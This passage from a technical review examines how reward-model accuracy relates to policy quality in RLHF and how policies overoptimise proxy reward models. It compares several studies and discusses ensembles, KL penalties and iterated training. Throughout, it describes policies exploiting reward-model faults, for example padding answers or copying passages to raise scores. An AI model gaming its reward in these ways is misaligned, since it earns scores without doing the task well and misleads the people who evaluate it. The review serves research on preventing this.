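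They also suggest that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting. But these models had the highest accuracy on held-out examples, so they had not merely memorised their training examples. Any harmful overfitting would have to appear elsewhere, such as on the new text that a policy writes during PPO. Wu and colleagues were wary of this problem, and declined to score ChatGPT's answers with their reward models because those models had been trained on T5-large's answers. T5-small's answers may also differ from T5-large's, though probably less than ChatGPT's do.

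### How independent the judges were

The three judges, which Chen and colleagues describe as independent and highly accurate, are probably Wu and colleagues' own reward models. Those models also used Longformer and QA-FEEDBACK, and their accuracies match the judges' to the decimal place. The top accuracies in Chen and colleagues' range (77%, 69% and 70%) also equal the judges' accuracies with the decimals dropped, so the most accurate reward model in each task may have been the judge itself or a close copy of it.

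This overlap should have favoured the most accurate reward model, because its policy trained on nearly the same scores that later decided the comparison. If that policy still lost, the cause is unlikely to be overoptimisation, which would not lower the scores from a judge that makes the same errors as the reward model. Either PPO made less progress with the most accurate reward model, or the difference was noise. Low reward variance, which Razin and colleagues study, could explain slow progress. The spread that Chen and colleagues report doesn't test this, because it appears to be the variation in reward during training, not among answers to the same prompt.

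The judges also make differences between policies look smaller. Suppose a judge is equally likely to misjudge good and bad sentences. If the true share of error-free sentences rose by 10 points, the share measured by a judge with 77.8% accuracy would rise by only 5.6 points (7.8 points judged correctly minus 2.2 judged backwards). With the relevance judge's accuracy of 69.6%, the measured rise would be 3.9 points. Smaller measured differences make it easier for random variation between runs to change the ranking, though they don't favour any particular reward model.

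Longer answers can also distort the results. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model from training, their policy copied large chunks of the passages and its answers became about three-quarters longer. Its completeness score rose from 0.27 to 0.74, while its word overlap with human-written answers fell. A poor reward model that encourages padding could therefore produce a policy that scores well on completeness.

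Some of the factuality models may have encouraged padding in this way. Wu and colleagues' training data for that task had 3,411 sentences without a factual error and 1,600 with one, so a model that always answered "no error" would be right 68% of the time. It would also give the policy a reward of 0.5 for every sentence, true or false. If the test sentences had a similar mix, the midpoint of Chen and colleagues' accuracy range, 70.5%, is barely better than always answering "no error". For relevance, that constant answer would be right only about 52% of the time, so "moderate" accuracy means something quite different there.

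### The best of many runs

Chen and colleagues list one random seed, 42, and report no repeated runs or error bars, whereas Wu and colleagues averaged every score over three runs. With a single run per reward model, luck can decide which policy scores highest, and choosing the highest point on a surface favours lucky runs.

If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of 20 reward models would produce the best policy only 5% of the time. Across nine separate comparisons (three tasks at three policy sizes), there would be a 63% chance that it never did. Finding that a less accurate reward model produced the best policy is therefore weak evidence that too much accuracy does harm. The evidence would be stronger if policy quality peaked at about the same reward model accuracy in repeated runs.

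Luck also affects which checkpoint appears most accurate. Wu and colleagues chose their reward models by accuracy on the development set, which has 500 questions. These probably provide about 900 labelled sentences for factuality, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. A checkpoint that leads by less than that may be no better than its neighbours. If so, training with it gives the policy no real advantage, which also makes a paradox more likely to appear in the results.

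Early stopping could have influenced the results in the same direction. Chen and colleagues stopped a run when its KL divergence exceeded 20, to prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model. This can cut training short when a good reward model gives a strong, consistent signal, and it can limit the harm a poor reward model does to the policy. Either effect would narrow or reverse the advantage of a more accurate reward model. Early stopping may have been rare, though, because with β at 0.3, a KL divergence of 20 subtracts 6 points from the reward, three times the maximum factuality reward for a four-sentence answer. Chen and colleagues do not report which runs stopped early.

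The completeness models may also have differed in how strongly their rewards affected the policy. The published settings divide every completeness score by 8.3 and multiply it by 0.3, so a raw difference of 8.3 between two answers becomes 0.3. A reward model's scores usually spread out as it trains. If Chen and colleagues used the same constants for every checkpoint, the early ones gave rewards so small that the KL penalty easily outweighed them, while the late ones affected the policy much more. The best policy might then come from a checkpoint whose rewards were a suitable size, regardless of its accuracy.

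Checkpoints from one training run differ in both accuracy and length of training, and a later checkpoint may be more confident as well as more accurate. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) instead varied accuracy by flipping some of the preference labels.

Wu and colleagues' original experiment, however, offers a little evidence that more accurate reward models produce better policies. They trained T5-large with PPO, once with their three reward models and once with a single model of overall preference, which was only 57.2% accurate. When people compared the two policies' answers to 200 questions, the three-model policy gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%. For overall quality it won 30.5% and lost 24.5%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The three models also gave feedback on individual sentences, so their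 advantage may have come from more detailed rewards instead of higher accuracy.

### A 7-billion-parameter policy and four public reward models

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, reached the opposite conclusion with a much larger policy. They used PPO to train Alpaca-7B against four reward models of about the same size, keeping the other settings fixed. Their data came from HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers.

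They first cleaned the data with GPT-4, which compared each pair of answers four times. They removed pairs on which its judgments split evenly, along with toxic, repeated and empty examples. The main test set then had 3,475 pairs on which GPT-4 agreed with the human label and 1,376 on which it preferred the other answer. Accuracy on this set therefore largely measures agreement with GPT-4, whose preference overrode the human label for 28% of the pairs.

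GPT-4 and three postgraduate annotators then compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. The last two columns give each policy's win, tie and loss percentages.

| Reward model | Accuracy on cleaned data | RewardBench average | GPT-4's verdict | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 59.2% | 56 / 11 / 33 | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 66.0% | 62 / 8 / 30 | 58 / 20 / 22 |
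| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 64.0% | 78 / 0 / 22 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 74.7% | 79 / 5 / 16 | 80 / 18 / 2 |

Ranking the policies by GPT-4 win rate gives the same order as ranking their reward models by accuracy, and the human win rates differ only in a tie at the top. With four reward models, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24. Ziya scores higher than Pythia on RewardBench, but the policy trained with Pythia was clearly better. In this experiment, accuracy on data close to the training task predicted policy quality better than RewardBench did.

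But the gaps in win rate don't closely match the gaps in accuracy. Pythia was only 1.8 points more accurate than Ziya, yet its policy's win rate was 16 points higher when GPT-4 judged and 22 points higher when humans did. Starling was 6.2 points more accurate than Pythia, but its policy's win rate was only 1 point higher with GPT-4 and no higher with humans, although it lost less often. Some other difference between Ziya and Pythia, such as the spread of their scores or the kinds of mistakes they made, must have mattered more than accuracy.

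Liu and colleagues also scored the policies with Starling-34B, a larger reward model, and these scores include an exception to the ranking. On the helpfulness prompts, the policy trained with Pythia averaged −7.2, higher than the −7.5 of the policy trained with Starling-7B, although Starling-7B had been 8 points more accurate on that type of prompt. One might have expected Starling-34B to favour the Starling-7B policy, since the two reward models are from the same family.

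Beaver, the least accurate reward model, ranked only 25.4% of the helpfulness pairs correctly. This is far worse than guessing, so reversing its scores would have made it fairly accurate. It may have rewarded caution at the expense of helpfulness, or its scores may have been misread. Without Beaver there are only three reward models, and three would fall in perfect order by chance one time in six.

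Beaver's policy still won twice as often as it lost in the human comparison. Liu and colleagues did not include Alpaca-7B before PPO, so their results don't show whether Beaver improved the policy or made it worse. They also report no repeated runs and don't say how many answers the win rates are based on. With 100 answers, a win rate near 60% would have a standard error of about 5 points. The gap between Beaver and Ziya could then be noise, but the much larger gap between Ziya and Pythia probably isn't.

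The link between accuracy and policy quality was probably exaggerated because GPT-4 both supplied the labels that defined accuracy and judged the policies. A reward model that learned GPT-4's quirks would score higher on accuracy, and the policy trained with it would also be rated higher. Starling-7B also came out of a project on training with AI feedback, which may have helped it match GPT-4's preferences. The annotators reached similar verdicts, which suggests that GPT-4's double role does not fully explain the link. However, their verdicts were not a fully independent check, because their instructions closely followed GPT-4's in telling them to prefer the less harmful answer, and then the more helpful one.

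Liu and colleagues also found that a more accurate reward model produced a better policy with PRO, a method that fine-tunes a model on ranked answers without reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model did better with Starling-34B (80.2% accurate) than with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model (59.4%). Because the two reward models differed by 20.8 percentage points, the result provides little evidence about whether the last few points of accuracy matter.

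### Where the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the range of accuracy. Liu and colleagues' reward models span 32 points of accuracy, and the clearest failures are at the lower end. Chen and colleagues do not recommend the worst reward models either. The two groups disagree about the top of the range, where Liu and colleagues have only Pythia and Starling, whose policies had almost equal win rates. A curve in which policy quality rises steeply with reward model accuracy and then flattens would fit Liu and colleagues' human verdicts. With some noise added, it would also often put Chen and colleagues' best policy below the top of the accuracy range.

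A real decline might also occur. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proved for a simplified kind of policy that some scoring errors speed up learning, for instance when a low score for a mediocre but likely answer stops the policy from settling on it. But whether errors help depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong, so lower accuracy alone doesn't make them useful.

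Differences in labelling may also matter. Cleaning removed the pairs that were hardest for GPT-4 to judge, so a gain in accuracy on Liu and colleagues' test set is more likely to reflect a clear difference in quality. In Wu and colleagues' relevance data, two workers agreed on only 83% of the sentence parts. All 20 of the relevance model's mistakes that Wu and colleagues examined concerned background information that could reasonably count as relevant or irrelevant. A reward model that matches the labels in more of these ambiguous cases has learned the labellers' habits more closely, but its policy won't necessarily write better answers.

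Cleaning the data can also help small policies directly. When Liu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, using the cleaned pairs raised its average Starling-34B score from −10.1 to −9.4. They did not run PPO with the same reward models on both the original and the cleaned data, so the effect of cleaning on their main result is unknown.

Alpaca-7B is at least nine times as large as Chen and colleagues' T5 models. It also received one score per answer, whereas the T5 models received rewards for individual sentences. Neither study varied model size and reward form separately. Together, the studies support avoiding reward models with accuracy near or below chance for a small policy, but they give no good reason to prefer a 70% accurate reward model to a 77% accurate one.

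## What happens when a policy is optimised too far against its reward model

The comparisons so far mostly scored each policy once, wherever its training happened to stop. The stopping point matters because training against the same reward model can improve a policy for a while and then make it worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall systematically, and later experiments on overoptimisation have largely copied its design.

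### The gold-reward experiment

Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models and the same kind of instruction prompts as Ouyang and colleagues, whose 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model. They scored pairs of the policy's answers with the gold model and always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held out a tenth of the resulting 100,000 labelled pairs as a test set and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with PPO and separately with best-of-n, and tracked the gold reward throughout. They set the SFT model's average gold reward to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold scores.

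In one of their examples, a weak proxy with 12 million parameters chose among sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice from 10 answers was "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). From 100 answers, it chose a sentence about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). From 30,000, it chose a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Results for single prompts fluctuate like this, but averages over many prompts form smooth curves.

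### The two curves

Gao and colleagues describe the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning (PPO): R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. α sets how steeply R rises at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's faults reduce it. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula for R using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They had no such advance prediction for PPO, but they checked that a curve fitted to the early part of a run extended reasonably well to the rest.

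The PPO curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − β log d − β, so at the peak log d = α/β − 1, which gives

d = e^(α/β − 1), KL = e^(2α/β − 2), R = β × e^(α/β − 1)

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gain then peaks at d = e^1.5 = 4.48, or a KL divergence of 20, where it is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79. The gain falls to zero when log d reaches α/β, which is at a KL divergence of 148. The KL divergence at this zero point is always e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak. For the best-of-n curve, the ratio is four. The next table adds a better reward model with the same α and a β of one third.

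| KL divergence | Gain with β = 0.4 | Gain with β = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 1.64 |
| 20 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
| 55 | 1.47 | 2.46 |
| 148 | 0.01 | 2.03 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the experiment. Under PPO, α was nearly the same for every size of proxy, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. Larger reward models therefore gave a higher peak and a later one, but hardly a faster start. (The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it has an infinite slope, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge this.)

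If that holds generally, a short PPO run is a poor way to compare reward models, because the policies trained against them have not yet had time to differ much. A fixed KL limit can cause a similar problem. Chen and colleagues stopped their T5 runs at a KL divergence of 20, which in this example is the peak for the weaker reward model but well short of the peak for the stronger one.

PPO also needed far more KL than best-of-n to improve the policy by the same amount, and to overoptimise it by the same amount. A KL limit found with best-of-n therefore can't be used to decide when to stop a PPO run. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO's gold reward peaked somewhat higher.

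### More preference data and lower loss

More labels also raised the gold reward, but only past a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times barely changed the loss on held-out pairs (0.684, against 0.686 after one pass and 0.693 for guessing). A single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models improved faster beyond the threshold but did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to reach it. This last result contradicted other internal findings at OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues warn that it may be peculiar to their set-up.

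They also guessed that two reward models with equal held-out loss would resist optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more data. Best-of-n with 1,000 samples gave what they call weak evidence for this, which lends some support to judging reward models by held-out performance, at least when the models differ greatly in size or data.

### What the KL penalty did

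Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, with a policy and proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, it slowed and eventually halted the policy's drift. But the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. The researchers caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

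Early stopping is still useful to a developer who has no gold model and so can't tell during training when the gold score has peaked.

### Does a larger policy overoptimise sooner?

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, and the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's faults more quickly. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less before its peak, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. After the same number of PPO steps, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence from its SFT model than the smaller one.

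This is encouraging for someone training a small policy, because it suggests that a small policy has more to gain from a given reward model and that the reward model largely determines where training should stop. But Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, which they acknowledge is very few, and neither was below 1 billion parameters.

A later experiment with smaller models seems to conflict with this. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from its starting point than the larger ones and began to overoptimise almost immediately.

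The two results are compatible because DPO uses the policy's log-ratios as an implicit reward. A smaller policy is therefore also a smaller reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that smaller reward models fail sooner under optimisation. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, answer length explained much more of the implicit reward at 1 billion parameters than at larger sizes, and weak reward models tend to learn crude shortcuts of this kind. Among models of the same size, they found no visible relationship between how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs and how good the summaries were.

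The PPO formula fitted the win rates well, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

### More labels or more optimisation

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in a revision from September 2026. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

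√( min(log M, K) )

The formula comes from a simple model in which every answer has a gold reward drawn from a normal distribution. The best of m draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best of m answers produces a KL divergence of about log m, which accounts for the K in the formula. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't support a choice among more than that, which accounts for the log M.

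The gain is limited by the smaller of K, the KL the policy has used, and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, log M is 9.2. If the policy has used only 4 units of KL, only more optimisation will help. Once K has passed about 9, only more labels can help, and their effect is weak. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises √(log M) from 3.03 to 3.39, or 12%. Doubling the gain would take M⁴ comparisons, so a dataset of 1,000 would have to grow to a trillion. The full version replaces M with pM, where p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so these thresholds are rough.

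Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter policy that supplied the answers. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which is right. When they added noise to the labels, log M fitted very slightly better. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted far worse in every case.

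Aouad and colleagues used 300 comparisons per prompt and increased M only by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might produce a different curve.

No PPO run supports the formula yet. Besides best-of-n, the researchers tested exponential tilting, which reweights the 8,192 sampled answers by e^(r/β), the factor that appears in the exact optimum of KL-penalised PPO. But PPO changes the policy's weights and can reach answers that would hardly ever appear in such a pool, and reward models are least reliable on those answers. The researchers list policy training as future work. In the PPO runs that varied the amount of data, Gao and colleagues and later Coste and colleagues (discussed below) also found that more labels help, but they didn't test the square root of the logarithm.

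The theory also doesn't predict the decline in gold reward after its peak. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the labels, so optimising it further can stop helping but can never do harm. A trained network makes additional errors, and a policy optimised against it can end up worse than it was at the peak. However, a KL limit of log M would be too strict for PPO, which needs much more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement.

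### Equal under best-of-n, unequal under PPO

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much the choice of method can matter. The researchers trained several 3-billion-parameter reward models on about 8,000 comparisons, each with votes from multiple annotators. They used each reward model to select answers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by best-of-n and, separately, to train the Llama model with PPO on 20,000 prompts. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, provided the gold reward on 500 held-out prompts.

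Two of the reward models used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. One learned from the share of votes for each answer (so a 3-to-1 split counts as 75%) and the other from the majority verdict alone. A third, the Gaussian reward model, predicts both a mean score r and a standard deviation s for each answer, and sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

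The fourth type adds what Fang and colleagues call anchors. An outside model rates each training answer, and the reward model learns to predict whether that rating is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of clearing the first and a 16% chance of clearing the second, then only r = 0 and s = 1 fit both figures.

The first three reward models performed about equally well under best-of-n, but under PPO the gold reward soon fell with the majority-label and Gaussian models. The anchored models did best under both methods. The table also gives their scores on two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE Preference, the second of which uses human votes on chatbot answers. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

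| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy | PPE accuracy | PPE Brier score | Gold reward under PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 | no rapid fall |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 | fell quickly |
| Gaussian | 73.2% | 57.7% | 0.242 | fell quickly |
| Anchored, rated by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 0.239 | stable and high |

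Of the first three reward models, the one that held up under PPO was the least accurate on RewardBench and the most accurate on PPE Preference. With only three models, either result could easily be luck, but anyone choosing among them by RewardBench would have picked one that failed.

Best-of-n may have missed the difference because it went up to only 64 samples, a KL divergence of 3.2, which barely tested the reward models. Another likely reason is the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-n. Training on vote shares gives narrower score gaps than training on majority verdicts, as Fang and colleagues confirmed. With the same KL coefficient (0.02), narrower gaps push the policy less, so the vote-share policy may have avoided overoptimisation by moving less. The Gaussian model's scale is arbitrary because doubling every r and every s leaves its predicted probabilities unchanged,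 so the preference data can't determine how hard its scores will push the policy. Unless the PPO program normalised the scores, some of the difference could come from scale rather than reward model quality. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence would separate the effects of scale and quality.

The anchored models' results are similarly hard to interpret, because the anchors bring in information from another, often better, model. One of the raters scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, far above any of the reward models in the table. Some of the anchored models' success may therefore come from copying a good rater rather than from the variance. Fang and colleagues do have one result that points to variance, though only under best-of-n. Selecting answers by a low quantile of the predicted reward, such as r − 1.28s, penalises uncertain scores, and it gave higher gold scores than selecting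 by the mean.

### Ensembles of reward models

Ensembles apply the same idea by treating disagreement between reward models as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed, which affects the output layer's starting values and the order of the examples. In most runs they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

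The five proxy reward models had similar losses on held-out pairs but could behave differently under optimisation. In a best-of-n test, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. This result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' weak evidence that loss predicts robustness, because their reward models differed much more from one another. Held-out loss may distinguish a poor reward model from a good one but be unable to rank five that are nearly identical.

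Coste and colleagues combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose answer A scores 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 6.0, and answer B scores 2.5 from all five. A has the higher mean (2.8) because one proxy's score is far too high. But A's minimum is 1.9, and its mean minus half the variance is 1.5, so the two more conservative methods rank B higher.

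Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation under PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and its policy then finished with a clearly lower gold reward. This would be expected if the penalty works like early stopping, since a large penalty stops the policy before it has made most of the gain.

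After 3,000 PPO steps, the policies trained with the variance rule beat those trained with single reward models on these shares of prompts, according to the gold model:

| Size of each proxy | Flipped labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 25% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | none | 60.2% |
| 44 million | 25% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion (6,000 steps) | 25% | 63.1% |

The standard deviations are 3 to 4 points, so the differences between rows mean little, but every row is well above 50%. Using the plain mean helped much less with the smallest proxies (50.8%). Four reward models gave most of the benefit, and a fifth added little. The gain persisted with the largest proxies, which were nearly as big as the policy, so an ensemble can help even when a developer already has the largest reward model the budget allows.

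An ensemble can only catch errors on which its members disagree. These five reward models shared a base model and a dataset, so if they all overrate long answers, their minimum score will be too high. Running five models also takes more memory and time, though this hardly matters with 44-million-parameter proxies.

### Updating the reward model during training

The other remedy is to collect new preferences on the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model, so that it stays accurate as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model as good as the first, the gain in gold reward is β × d × log k larger than with a single round. In the earlier example (β = 0.4, d = 4.48), a second round would add 1.24 to the gold reward, a third 0.73 and a fourth 0.52.

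Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this with PPO on a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy. They justified the small size partly by Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size doesn't change the shape of the curve. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy reward model with 70 or 160 million parameters was trained on these pairs. PPO then ran for 6,000 steps. Most results are averages over eight random seeds, far more than in most of the experiments described so far.

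Gold reward rose and overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but every variant still overoptimised a little after four rounds. For most variants, improvement slowed after the third round. Training each new proxy on the pairs from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest pairs or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round was also safest. Policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, because training with a new reward model then has to correct bad behaviour as well as instil good behaviour.

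Part of this improvement may come from having more data. The first proxy was trained on 1,000 comparisons, below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found, while the fourth was trained on 4,000. Comparing the fourth proxy with one trained on 4,000 pairs that all came from the SFT model would isolate the benefit of fresh answers.

New labels are expensive when people provide them. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes SAVE, a method that updates the reward model without new human labels. The reward model has a second output that estimates the average score of the policy's answers to a prompt. During training, SAVE compares each new answer's score with this average and discards answers that score close to it. It then updates the reward model to raise the remaining scores that are above the average and lower those that are below it.

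The SAVE experiments used a 3-billion-parameter reward model and GRPO, not PPO. For each policy, the table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard v2.0, both judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Policy | Before training | Fixed reward model | Reward model updated during training | New policy, final updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.4%; 2.0% | 16.3%; 2.2% | 17.9%; 2.2% | 20.2%; 2.6% |
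| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 50.0%; 31.9% | 51.7%; 30.2% | 53.3%; 33.5% | 54.2%; 33.9% |

The gains are modest, and a new policy did best when it trained on the finished reward model from the start. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 20% has a standard error of up to 1.4 points. The 3-billion-parameter policy's rise from 16.3% to 17.9% could therefore be noise, but its rise to 20.2% is more convincing. The reward model's average accuracy over six benchmarks rose only from 76.0% to 76.7% with the smaller policy and to 77.3% with the larger one.

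SAVE gives the reward model no outside information about which answers are good. If the reward model already overrates long answers, the update will treat them as good examples and strengthen the error. The method is also sensitive to details such as how the average score is obtained. When Wang and colleagues replaced the learned average with the actual mean score of each group of answers, the reward model's accuracy fell to about 69%. They measured the policies by final win rate and did not track a gold reward as KL divergence grew, so their results are evidence of somewhat better policies but not direct evidence of less overoptimisation. Wolf and colleagues' experiment is more relevant to PPO on a small policy, and it relied on new labels in every round.

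## Reward models trained on partly flipped labels

Gao and colleagues varied the quality of their reward models by changing model size and the amount of training data. Wen and colleagues kept both fixed and flipped some of the labels instead. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, but swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in a random sample of the pairs, and the size of that sample differed for each model. They wanted to know how well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality, and whether another test predicts it better.

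### Ten reward models and ninety comparisons

All ten reward models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the policy and is much larger than the small models this report covers. The training data was about 105,000 pairs from eight public collections. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. Accuracy here means agreement with the gold model, not with human labels.

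The test prompts came from RewardBench. Best-of-n selected from 1,280 answers to each of 2,733 prompts. PPO ran without a KL penalty, as in most of Gao and colleagues' runs. The 90 combinations needed only ten PPO policies, one per reward model, because any of the reward models can score any policy.

To compare results across gold models, Wen and colleagues define a normalised drop ratio:

ratio = (G_proxy − G_start) / (G_gold − G_start)

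Each G is an average gold reward: G_start for the policy before training, G_proxy after training on the proxy, and G_gold after training on the gold model with the same settings. Suppose the policy starts at 1.0 and reaches 3.0 after training on gold, but 2.5 after training on a proxy. The ratio is 1.5 / 2.0 = 0.75, so training on the proxy produced three-quarters of the gain from training on gold. A proxy that lowered the gold reward to 0.6 would give a ratio of −0.2.

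The paper treats this ratio as an estimate of "policy regret", although regret normally means a shortfall, which would be 0.25 in the example. A higher ratio is better, so a positive correlation between accuracy and regret in the paper means that more accurate reward models produced better policies.

The ratio also has a practical weakness under PPO, because its denominator depends on a training run too. If the run on the gold model goes badly, the possible gain looks small, which makes the ratios for all nine proxies too large. Wen and colleagues did find more extreme values under PPO than under best-of-n.

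### How well accuracy predicted the policies

| Measure of agreement between accuracy and policy quality | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

Kendall's coefficient is the share of comparisons in which two rankings agree minus the share in which they disagree. A value of 0.465 means that the more accurate of two reward models produced the better policy about 73% of the time, compared with 83% for best-of-n. The mean reciprocal rank measures how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate reward model. The score is 1 if that model's policy is the best, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Picking at random among nine reward models would average 0.31, so choosing by accuracy helps, but under PPO it often fails to find the model that gives the best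 policy.

Accuracy alone can't explain the ratios. If reward model A agrees with B on 80% of pairs, B also agrees with A on 80%, so swapping the proxy and the gold model leaves accuracy unchanged. But swapping them changed the ratios, both with best-of-n and with PPO.

Wen and colleagues explain the weaker PPO result by saying that best-of-n is more local and stable. PPO can move much further from the starting policy, and so from the test answers. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, PPO's KL divergence from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO also adds the randomness of a training run, while picking the best of 1,280 answers on thousands of prompts involves little randomness.

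But the gap between the methods depends on the test answers. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of RewardBench's own, Spearman's coefficient was 0.644 for best-of-n and 0.648 for PPO. The mean reciprocal rank was still higher for best-of-n, at 0.598 against 0.551.

If distance from the starting policy is the problem, a KL penalty should make PPO easier to predict. The results partly agree:

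| KL coefficient | Spearman | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

With a moderate penalty, accuracy ranked the policies better overall but was worse at finding the best one. A penalty coefficient of 0.5 could make training collapse. The first row and the main experiment both use the same reward models without a penalty, yet Spearman's coefficient was 0.610 in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If it comes from repeating the runs, chance alone can move Spearman's coefficient by 0.13, about two-thirds of the penalty's apparent benefit.

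### Which answers and prompts to test on

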